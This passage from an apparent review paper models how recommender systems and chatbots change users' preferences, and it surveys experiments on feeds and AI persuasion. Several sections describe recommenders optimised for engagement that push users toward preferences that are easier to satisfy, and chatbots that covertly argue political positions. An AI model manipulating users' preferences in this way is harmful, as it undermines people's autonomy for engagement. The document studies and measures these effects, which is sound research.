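where η sets the strength of the effect, and the model then rescales p to length 1.

If the system shows the same item every time, a user who likes it at all ends up pointing exactly at it, and a user who dislikes it ends up pointing exactly away from it. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from the item is at about 34 degrees after ten showings and 14 after twenty. A user at exactly 90 degrees doesn't move, but this fixed point is unstable because any slight leaning grows.

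The law multiplies the user's liking for an item, p·q, by the item's direction, q. Showing the opposite item, −q, changes the sign of both, so the effect is the same. A user who agrees with an article therefore becomes just as committed by reading its direct opposite. Mixing in opposing views, a common suggestion for recommenders, does nothing to moderate the user under this law. It does help in the model of Rossi and colleagues, where a random mix of the two positions on average halves the initial leaning of the reader with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Dean and Morgenstern cite an earlier proof by Hązła and colleagues that biased assimilation almost surely polarises a population even when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content.

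The law has no anchor, so when the recommendations stop, p stays where it is. The catalogue determines which positions are reachable. If the system always shows each user the closest item, users with somewhat different tastes all converge on that item, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". By choosing at random among several items, the system can bring a user to directions between them. For example, an even mix of two items 60 degrees apart draws the user towards the direction halfway between. Dean and Morgenstern prove this kind of convergence when users become less sensitive over time. If sensitivity stays constant, each item keeps moving p, so it never quite settles. They also show that the target direction must lie within the cone that the items span, after reversing any items that a user at the target would dislike. They use this to keep users close to their initial preferences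 when no single item matches them.

The third effect that Curmei and colleagues model is operant conditioning, in which creatures do more of what has been rewarded. The standard example is B. F. Skinner's rat, which presses a button more and more often because food comes out. In their version the user compares each item with an average of past experience. The surprise s is positive if the item was better than expected and negative if it was worse, and

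next x = x + γ|s|(±v − x)

where v is the item, with a plus sign for good surprises and a minus sign for bad ones. Bad surprises have larger effects. Take a user at 0.5 who sees an item at 1, with γ = 0.1. A surprise of +0.5 moves them up by 0.025, while a surprise of −0.5 moves them down by 0.075, because the new target is −1.

In simulations with a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, this law produces cycles. The first item pleases the user, who moves towards it and rates it higher the next time. The user's expectations then rise to match the ratings, and a small random disappointment moves the user away from the item. Ratings drop while expectations are still high, which causes more disappointment, until the user has hardly any preference left. Eventually expectations fall far enough for something to please the user again.

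Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature they reviewed. They suggest that the equation may be wrong, or that nobody has studied this type of repeated stimulus. They also acknowledge that conditioning is a theory of behaviour, and that treating it as a change in preferences is an extra assumption. The cycles still make the law testable. Under mere exposure, ratings should stay fairly constant even as the recommended content changes, while under conditioning they should swing up and down.

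Combinations of their three laws keep preferences within bounds if the strengths add up to no more than 1. They criticise an earlier model in which repeated recommendations make a preference grow forever, because unlimited interest in one kind of content isn't plausible. Keeping preferences within bounds seems a sensible minimum test for any proposed law.

The law can also change which recommender looks best. When preferences are static, the best trade-off between ratings and variety comes from a "softmax" rule, which picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings. When Curmei and colleagues simulated mere exposure, a recommender designed to change users' preferences, by continuing to push them in the direction they had last moved, did better on both ratings and variety.

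### Habits and tipping points

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, build on Stigler and Becker's idea that past consumption leaves a stock behind. Without an optional term for spending on changing the stock deliberately, their law is

dS/dt = c − δS

where S is the stock, c is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. It has the same form as von Weizsäcker's law of taste change, and S likewise settles under constant consumption, here at c/δ. The equation alone is therefore no more dramatic than the reader's.

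The model can produce addiction because c depends on S. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. When this effect is strong enough, there can be two steady levels of consumption, with the lower one unstable and the higher one stable. People who start below the lower level drift down to abstinence, and people who start above it move to the higher one.

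As an invented example, suppose the strength of a person's habit of watching short videos, S, fades by a tenth each day and grows by the number of hours they watch. Left to themselves, they watch 0.5S²/(S² + 4) hours a day, so viewing grows slowly with the habit at first, then faster, and then levels off below half an hour. Besides zero, S has an unstable fixed point at S = 1 and a stable one at S = 4, where the person watches 0.4 hours a day.

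Now an autoplay feature makes someone with no habit watch 0.3 hours a day. If the company removes the feature after three days, S is 0.81 and the habit dies out. If it removes the feature after four days, S is 1.03 and the habit slowly grows to 4 without the feature. Breaking the habit then takes longer. A week without videos lowers S from 4 to only 1.9, so the habit comes back, but two weeks lower S to 0.9 and the habit dies out.

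Influence on this viewer can therefore be temporary or permanent depending on its size, unlike influence on either version of the reader. Becker and Murphy use the same mechanism to explain how temporary events, such as a period of stress, can lead to permanent addiction. They also use it to explain why relatively few people consistently consume small amounts of highly addictive goods such as cigarettes and cocaine. A short trial could mislead an app developer, because three days of data would not show what happens after the fourth.

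Becker and Murphy, like Stigler and Becker, hold that underlying preferences never change. They add that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. A modeller can use the stock equation without accepting this. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality is weak enough to include people who ignore the future completely, who can also become addicted.

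### Jumps between states

Some preference changes look like jumps between separate states, as when a person joins a movement, loses their faith or becomes a vegetarian within a short time. The natural model for these changes is a transition function over a few such states, the general form that Dean and Morgenstern describe for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a reader is either neutral (0) or committed (1). On each day that the app shows an article at 1, the reader switches to the other state with probability 0.1. If many such readers all start neutral, the committed share is 0.10 after one such day, 0.18 after two, about 0.34 after five and 0.45 after ten, and approaches 0.5.

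These are exactly the anchored reader's numbers, but under the linear law everyone ends up halfway to the pole, whereas under the jump law half the readers are fully committed on any given day and the rest are neutral. A platform that records only the average opinion can't tell the two laws apart. It would need to follow individuals, or at least look at the distribution of opinions.

In the jump model, whether the change lasts depends on the probability that a committed reader returns to neutral. If that probability stays at 0.1 per day after the app stops, the committed share falls by a tenth each day, as it does for the mirrored reader. If it is zero, readers never leave the committed state, and an app that converts only one neutral reader in a hundred per day would convert about 97% of them within a year.

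### A simulation of many users

The choice of law also affects conclusions about whole populations. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate 500 users of a short-video app over 1,000 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. Opinions and videos lie between −1 and 1. The law of change is

next x = λ[wu + (1 − w)x] + (1 − λ)x(0)

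where w is the fraction of the video that the user watches. This fraction is higher when the user and the video are on the same side and hold strong positions. The recommender scores videos by how much the user has liked and watched them before and by how popular they currently are with everyone, then chooses by a softmax rule. One set of runs starts with most users near the centre, and the other starts with two opposing camps.

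The main runs set λ to 0.9. If a user keeps watching half of every video and all the videos have the same stance, they end up about 82% of the way from their initial opinion to that stance, compared with 50% for the reader in our example. Davidson and Ye repeated everything with λ at 0.2, which lowers the figure to about 11%. These supplementary results show the effect of a strong anchor.

Davidson and Ye's first finding is that neutral populations are easier to polarise than already divided ones. When the recommender relied heavily on what each user had liked before, opinions in the neutral population became about 34% more dispersed, while the divided population moved slightly closer together. This finding depends on the weak anchor. With λ at 0.2, even the neutral population became less polarised at every setting of the softmax rule. Davidson and Ye describe the results of the two versions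 as similar, but the direction of this effect changes between them.

The second finding is that polarisation depended on the variety of videos. When the only videos were at −1 and 1, both populations became extremely polarised. With three to nine different stances, polarisation fell, and it fell most when one stance was exactly neutral. With eleven or more, opinions hardly changed. This last result probably holds under many laws, because with enough variety the recommender can show each user something close to their existing view, much like the mirroring app. The benefit of neutral videos is less certain, because it requires a law under which people move towards content they don't particularly care for. Under Dean and Morgenstern's law, an item that the user neither likes nor dislikes has no effect.

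Third, polarisation fell when the recommender gave more weight to overall popularity, with a sharp change once popularity made up more than half of the score. One video would then go viral, and opinions gathered around it. This result was similar for both values of λ, but it relies on another assumption, that a neutral video has a watch rate of 50% whatever the user thinks, which comes from the formula for w. Davidson and Ye list this as a limitation because it understates how much moderate users watch neutral content.

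The same formula also makes neutral videos very persuasive to people with strong views. With λ at 0.9, a user who starts at 0.9 watches about 1% of a video at −1 and moves to 0.88. The same user watches half of a neutral video and moves to about 0.50 in a single step. Virality reduced polarisation in these simulations because the viral video was nearly always neutral or close to it, and the law let such a video move users with strong views a long way. If the viral video had been at 0.8, the same law would have gathered the users near 0.8, where they would disagree less with each other and hold more extreme views.

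## Inferring hidden preferences and their dynamics from behaviour

The modeller needs a choice model to infer the reader's hidden position x from their behaviour. The choice model gives the probability of each response for each possible value of x. The modeller then fits the law of change to the inferred positions, so a mistake in the choice model can look like a change in the reader's preferences.

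### From preferences to clicks

The most common choice model is the Boltzmann or softmax model. If r(i) is how much a person would enjoy option i, the probability that they choose it is

P(i) = e^(βr(i)) / (e^(βr(1)) + e^(βr(2)) + …)

with one term below the line for each option on offer. The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick their favourite almost every time.

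Suppose the app offers one article at 0 and one at 1, enjoyment is −(u − x)² as before, and β is 2. A reader at 0 gets enjoyment of 0 from the first article and −1 from the second. Since e⁰ is 1 and e⁻² is about 0.135, this reader clicks the article at 1 with probability 0.135/1.135, or 12%. A reader at 0.5 clicks it half the time, and a reader at 1 clicks it 88% of the time. If the app records five clicks on each article over ten days, the best single estimate of the reader's position is 0.5, provided the reader hasn't moved during that time.

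*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how econometrics and machine learning arrived at this formula separately. Economists usually attribute the randomness to the observer's ignorance. They assume that people choose what is best for them, but for reasons partly missing from the data. Much of machine learning treats the randomness as error by the person choosing. For example, a reader at 0 who clicks the article at 1 may know the person who wrote it, or may have clicked by mistake.

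The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is probably a favourable case, because drivers' preferences are unlikely to change much while the data are collected.

One ambiguity arises because the formula depends only on the product of β and the enjoyment. If a reader's clicks become more consistent, the reader may have come to like one side more strongly, or may just be choosing more carefully.

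### Tracking a preference that moves

When x can change between clicks, old clicks are evidence about an earlier x. The standard remedy is filtering, which keeps a set of probabilities for the person's current state and updates them in two steps. It first uses the law of change to predict how the state has changed since the last observation. It then shifts probability towards the states that made the new behaviour likely.

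Take the jump law, under which a reader is either neutral (0) or committed (1) and switches with probability 0.1 a day. Say the app starts with a 20% probability that the reader is committed. The prediction for the next day is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The reader then clicks the article at 1, which a committed reader does 88% of the time and a neutral one 12%. The corrected probability is

(0.26 × 0.88) / (0.26 × 0.88 + 0.74 × 0.12) ≈ 72%

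The next day's prediction is 68%. Another click on the article at 1 would raise it to 94%, and a click on the article at 0 would lower it to 22%.

The app's inference from a click depends heavily on the assumed law of preference change. Suppose the app gives a reader a 2% probability of being committed rather than neutral, and the reader clicks the article at 1. The click raises that probability to 49% if the app assumes a daily switching probability of 0.1, but to only 14% if it assumes 0.001, in which case the app treats the click as a fluke.

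### Learning the law from interaction logs

Nobody knows the true law governing how real users' preferences change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed learning it from a platform's logs, then using it to forecast how a new recommender would shift preferences before anyone deploys it.

They tested the proposal on simulated users, because real logs never contain the true preferences needed to check an estimate. Each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites. The recommender shows a menu of different item types, and the user picks a type with probability proportional to its share of the menu times e^(β × engagement).

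Users start at around 130 degrees. β varies around the circle, with one peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270. Users near 270 degrees choose what they like more reliably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users there.

The simulated preferences change according to a rule from an economic theory in which people drift towards convenient preferences. Users expect the imbalances in today's menus to grow, so if one type of item is twice as common as another, they expect it to become eight times as common. They then tend to adopt preferences that those future menus would satisfy, although their current preferences get nine tenths of the weight.

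Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 logs of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The network takes a user's past menus and choices as input and outputs probabilities for the user's next preference. The choice model, which they assume is known, converts these into probabilities for the next click, and training adjusts the network until the predicted clicks fit the logged ones. The network therefore learns how preferences change without any data on the preferences themselves.

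To forecast the effect of a new recommender on a user, the procedure repeats four steps:

1. The network estimates the user's next preference from the history so far.
2. The new recommender picks a menu.
3. The program draws a simulated click from the estimate and the choice model.
4. It adds the menu and the click to the history.

Averaging many runs gives a forecast for any later date. A variant estimates what someone's preferences would have been if another recommender had served them from the start. It first infers the user's initial preference from later clicks, and it was somewhat less accurate.

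The network's estimates of the next preference were almost as good as those of a filter given the true law. It also forecast fairly well how 1,000 users would change under a recommender that always shows an even mix of everything. This was a mild test of generalisation, because in half of the training logs the recommender showed that mix 80% of the time.

The estimates were also robust to some error in the assumed β, though larger errors made them worse. Wrong choice models predicted clicks less accurately, so a modeller could compare candidates on held-out clicks. This helps only when the candidates predict different clicks.

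### A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences

Even with a forecast of a user's preferences, the designer needs a way to flag shifts that look unwanted. Carroll and colleagues start from "safe shifts", changes that the designer is willing to trust. They take the items the user actually picked and ask how engaging these would have been if the user's preferences had developed in a trusted way. It is a warning sign if the items would have been much less engaging than they actually were.

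The penalised recommender relies on two trusted accounts of how a user's preferences could develop. In the first, they stay as they began. In the second, called natural preference shifts, they develop as they would under an even mix of recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of engagement measured by the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

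The table gives the results when both training and scoring used the true simulated users. "Myopic" recommenders consider only the next step, while the long-horizon ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
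| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and gathered users in one region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty brought preferences much closer to the trusted paths, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is large enough to matter to a company.

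The higher total is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender was trained on it. A more useful result comes from the recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained in the learned simulator, without access to the true users. When scored on the true users, the penalised one reached 15.52 and the ordinary one 3.36.

The learned model was less reliable for auditing recommenders. It estimated the total for the ordinary recommender from this experiment at 7.17 instead of 3.36, and that recommender's score under natural preferences at 1.48 instead of −1.83. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but an auditor who relied on its estimates would have badly underestimated the problem. A likely reason for the errors is that this recommender pushes users towards preferences that are rare in the logs.

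The study was done entirely in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards shifting preferences. They expect real preference changes to depend on beliefs about the world too, so modelling them might require much more, and more varied, data. They define a "preference" as whatever explains a user's choice at that moment, so it may miss longer-term wants. This definition also assumes that users have stored preferences, which research on constructed preferences disputes.

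They also had to assume the choice model. They considered learning it together with the law of change, but the standard algorithm for this requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions. They note that even with the choice model fixed, different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices. This did not cause problems in their experiments, where they restricted the network's output to smooth bumps on the circle.

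### Pooling many people

One person's log covers few of the states they could reach. Carroll and colleagues sketched a way around this by pooling data from many people, in the 2024 paper that introduced the DR-MDP. The modeller groups people who are in the same cognitive state and runs a reward-learning method on each group, which gives one reward function per state. The modeller then estimates the transition probabilities from many people's trajectories.

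The procedure assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and that everyone's state changes according to the same law. The sample must include every reachable state, and the trajectories must include every transition. The procedure also assumes that the modeller can observe each person's cognitive state, which is hidden from the app. The 2022 method doesn't need this last assumption, but it has to assume the choice model instead.

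The shared law can fail without any obvious sign. Suppose half of an app's readers have an anchor at 0 and half have none, all of them are at 0.45, and the app now mirrors their positions. The anchored readers lose a tenth of their position each day and the others lose nothing, so we would estimate a loss of 5% a day from the pooled data. After 20 days the pooled law predicts that everyone is at 0.16, but half the readers are at 0.05 and half are still at 0.45. Adding the anchor to θ would fix this, but would also add another hidden quantity to estimate and many more states to cover.

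### Drifting preferences and language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, but they infer preferences from comparisons instead of clicks. People pick the better of two responses, and the developers infer a reward function from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. If the comparisons span a long period, some of them reflect preferences that people no longer hold.

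*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on the date and gives older comparisons less weight. In one experiment, a comparison about 14 time steps old counted half as much as a new one. The experiment used survey questions on global issues to simulate a gradual drift over 100 steps from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. A Llama 2 model trained with the discount predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that weight all dates equally. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

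This approach assumes only a limit on the total drift, not a particular law of change, and it ignores what causes the drift. That is fine if the drift comes from outside the app. But if the app itself has moved a reader from 0 to 0.45, discounting old clicks removes the evidence of where the reader started, and the app keeps serving content at 0.45 as though the reader had got there without its influence.

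Li, Paranjape and colleagues (*HorizonBench*, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a change of preference from conversation. To make the changes realistic, they first followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. After 17.5% of participants' planned life events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The 17.5% includes cases where the event may not have caused the change.

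Li and colleagues then generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences change at a similar rate. A user mentions a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying in that conversation what they now prefer. The model later has to pick which of five replies suits the user. When the preference has changed, one of the other four replies suits the old preference.

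The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The questions are harder than those in everyday use, because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. Two of the newest models failed to infer the change from the conversations they were given: supplying only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

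Li and colleagues started from known preferences and generated conversations from them because the true preferences can't be recovered from real histories. They point out that the same history can fit several different sequences of preferences.

### What behaviour cannot tell apart

A changed belief can look like a changed preference. Suppose a reader values a well-researched article at 2 and a poor one at 0, and thinks half of an outlet's articles are well researched. Their expected enjoyment of an article is 1. It rises to 1.5 if they come to value a well-researched article at 3, or if they come to believe that 75% of the articles are well researched. The outlet gets the same extra clicks either way, but correcting a mistaken belief would undo the increase only in the second case.

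Learning causes a similar confusion, because people who are still working out how to get what they want change their behaviour while their reward function stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that none is possible in other cases.

Menus also make preferences harder to infer from clicks. A reader at 0.5 enjoys articles at 0 and at 1 equally. If 88% of the feed is at 1, this reader clicks on articles at 1 about 88% of the time, the same rate as a reader at 1 with a balanced feed. The menu term in the 2022 choice model corrects for this when the log records every menu, but it can't correct for links from friends or for other apps. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) makes the more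 general point that a model's fit to recommender logs does not determine how much of a user's behaviour comes from hidden context and how much from the way preferences work.

Biases make preferences even harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the rule that turns wants into behaviour, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a reader who always clicks the angriest headline might like anger and choose well, hate anger and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and click it anyway. All three accounts fit every click, and they would still fit if we knew what the reader would do in every possible situation.

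Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. A realistic account has to spell out the person's biases, while "they do whatever they do" needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. An account in which the person wants the exact opposite is about as short as the realistic one, since it only reverses two signs. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

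They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", claims about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't provide. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and it rules out a reader who hates anger but clicks on it every time. Most people would also rule this reader out, but not because of anything in the clicks.

### Two models with the same clicks

The problem does not depend on perverse readers. Here are two ordinary models of the reader, both with β = 2.

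In the preference model, x starts at 0 and follows the anchored law from the previous section. An article's pull on the reader is β times its enjoyment:

−2(u − x)² = −2u² + 4xu − 2x²

The last term is the same for every article on the menu, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only −2u² + 4xu affects clicks.

In the habit model, the reader's position stays at 0 for good. Reading builds up a habit h, which draws clicks towards one side without adding any enjoyment. An article's pull is −2u² + hu, and the habit starts at 0 and follows

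next h = h + 0.1(4u − h) + 0.1(0 − h)

This is the anchored law multiplied by four, so h equals 4x on every day. The two models therefore give the same click probabilities for every menu after every sequence of articles.

Suppose the app shows an article at 1 each day and then lets the reader choose between one at 0 and one at 1. If we ignore any effect of that choice on the reader, both models predict that the chance of picking the article at 1 rises from 12% to about 45% over ten days. In the preference model, the reader has moved to 0.45 and now rates the article at 1 as −0.31, up from −1. In the habit model, they still rate it as −1 but click on it more often. To please this reader, the app should show articles near 0.45 according to the preference model and at 0 according to the habit model. A check on how far the app has shifted preferences would find a large shift under the preference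 model and none under the habit model.

Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people act in a fixed decision context as a fallback when preferences are hidden. Giving every reader the same test menu prevents the effects of menus from being confused with those of preferences. But the preference model and the habit model would get identical scores, so the comparison measures only a change in behaviour. Asking readers to rate the articles might distinguish the two models, if we assume that habit doesn't affect ratings.

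Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for people who learn from experience. For example, if a news source's articles are good 80% of the time and a reader recognises only three quarters of the good ones, that reader behaves exactly like an unbiased reader of a source whose articles are good 60% of the time. In simulations of this kind of bias, classifiers given only the users' actions scored 50%, the same as guessing.

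Intervening helps detect some biases. Under confirmation bias, people who expect an option to be good tend to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues simulated an observer that makes the option fail repeatedly, so that unbiased users give up on it while biased ones carry on. This separated the two groups almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer could also dictate what users chose, and within 27 when it could not. The method would not identify the reader who overlooks good articles, because that reader sees the failures correctly. Whether passive observation can detect confirmation bias remains an open question.

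Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with people who have consented, using counter-evidence that participants can verify.

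## Checking the assumed dynamics against experiments on people

A platform's logs record what readers did, but not what they would have come to think without the platform. Randomised experiments solve this problem, at least on average. If researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots, any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the feed or chatbot.

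To support a law like the anchored reader's, such experiments have to measure how far one exposure moves people, how fast the effect fades when exposure stops, and whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, level off or reverse. The reader example used invented values, such as a return toward the anchor of a tenth a day.

Most studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group past about 4% of the others.

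### How far one exposure moves people

The largest effects come from open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked UK adults to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rate it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI raised agreement by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8. Of the people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

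Arguments that a chatbot makes in passing persuade people far less than an openly persuasive conversation does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered US voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI. The eight weeks of passing arguments moved people by 0.034 SD, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36 SD.

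Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the topic, but this explains only part of the gap. Among people whose chatbot did argue its side at least once, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD. The sentences naming UBI totalled a median of 54 words in these conversations, compared with 212 in the open one. A law of change therefore needs a term for the strength of an exposure as well as its stance, but the reader's law has only the stance u.

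Under Dean and Morgenstern's law, people move away from content they dislike. But when Velez and colleagues' chatbots argued against what people already thought, people moved towards the argument on average. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) relies on repulsion between opposing camps, yet it acknowledges that controlled experiments find little evidence of people shifting away. A minority could still shift away even if the average person does not.

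The evidence for the linear law, in which the pull grows with the gap, is mixed. The law predicts that people with strong opposing views move furthest. In Velez and colleagues' data, the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people far from the midpoint, although this result depends on including those who started neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less to begin with, which fits the law better.

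AI writing assistants influence people differently. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which assistants with biased suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they held afterwards. The paper itself finds that writers stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the assistant's suggestions. A law of preference change for such a product would have to count the user's own sentences as part of the exposure.

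Changes to a social media feed mostly have small effects. In an early experiment with 689,003 users (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in people's feeds for one week. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect of 0.02 SD.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a narrower kind of content, posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that moved these posts up or down their feeds. After a week with fewer such posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. After a week with more of them, they felt 2.5 degrees colder.

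### How fast the effect fades

Velez and colleagues planned to measure how long their UBI effects lasted, but dropped the follow-up because the arguments made in passing had so little effect. A pilot they ran on the same platform is more useful here. For about a week in July 2026, they randomly assigned 4,423 participants to a chatbot that argued that social media benefits mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, and paid people to discuss the subject. They then stopped instructing the chatbots to do either, and kept asking participants the same five questions for two months.

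Suppose the effect shrinks by the same fraction every week, as it would under the anchored law once the articles stop. It fell from 0.173 SD to 0.101 SD in the first three weeks, so the share remaining after each week is the cube root of 0.101/0.173, or about 0.84. The effect therefore shrinks by about 16% a week, or 2.5% a day, which is a quarter of the rate in the reader example. The table compares the later surveys with the effects predicted from this rate.

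| Weeks since first survey | Measured effect (SD) | Predicted effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | (used for the estimate) |
| 3 | 0.101 | (used for the estimate) |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The fit is good, but each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, so many other rates would fit too. Even if we treat the first figure as exact, the data are consistent with rates from about 5% to 45% a week.

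The estimate also assumes that everyone returns at the same rate to a fixed anchor, and that the balanced group shows where the others would have been without the one-sided chatbot. It further assumes that the first survey, sent while the instructions were still active, measured the effect at its full size, and that the people who answered later surveys (52–66% of the sample) resemble those who didn't. Response rates hardly differed between the two groups, which supports the last assumption, but the pilot can't test the others.

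Longer follow-ups suggest that a single rate of return is wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. At a return rate of 16% a week, 46% would remain after one month, which is close, but less than 0.1% would remain after ten months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again, mostly about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained.

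The studies used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. The anchor may have moved slightly towards the new opinion, or most people may have returned fully to their original opinions while a few changed their minds permanently. Averages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other outcomes seem to fade at different speeds:

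- **Donations.** In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised giving by 21 pence, but about four and a half months later they could detect no effect on a new donation decision. If 14% of the effect had survived, it would have been about 3 pence, probably too little to detect.
- **Moods.** Piccardi and colleagues found that people with fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger (out of 100) while scrolling, but no detectable difference in a survey after the experiment. The later survey asked about the whole past week on a coarser scale, so part of the difference may come from the question.
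- **Moral judgements.** In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a trial with about 50 people, the shift towards the chatbot's position was still present after two weeks and slightly larger. Answers in the control condition had also become much more scattered by then, so the apparent growth is weak evidence.

### Whether repetition adds up

If small effects accumulate, weekly surveys should show the effect growing over time. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants in seven of the eight weeks and found no detectable effect in any of those weeks and no upward trend. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities to bring up UBI received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest opportunities, but their views shifted no more than the other group's.

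Fading alone can't explain this. Suppose a passing argument worked as well as an open conversation, and its effect then faded by 16% a week. Someone who encountered it once, at a random point in the eight weeks, would on average still show an effect of about 0.19 SD at the end, nearly three times the 0.068 SD estimated for people who actually encountered it. The passing arguments must have had a weak effect, or one that faded much faster. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, which hints at faster fading. But Velez and colleagues chose this comparison afterwards, and the people in it were not a random group.

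The longest feed experiment also shows little sign that effects accumulate. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Together the algorithms reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 SD and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. With a weekly return of 16%, the anchored law implies that a small, steady push levels off at about six times its first week's effect, but the change after months was no bigger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This suggests the effect levels off quickly, although the algorithms were different and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers.

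In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' positions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching the other way had no detectable effect.

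The anchored law predicts a return in the second group. If the algorithm had earlier moved those users by the same 0.12 SD, a return of 16% a week would have undone more than 0.08 SD in seven weeks. As a possible explanation, Gauthier and colleagues point out that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users who turn it off still see the accounts they already follow.

In a control model, the list of followed accounts belongs to the world state. Influence can therefore last because it has changed a person's surroundings, even if the person would drift back in other surroundings. A modeller who left the list out would conclude that the user has no anchor to drift back to. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study couldn't measure.

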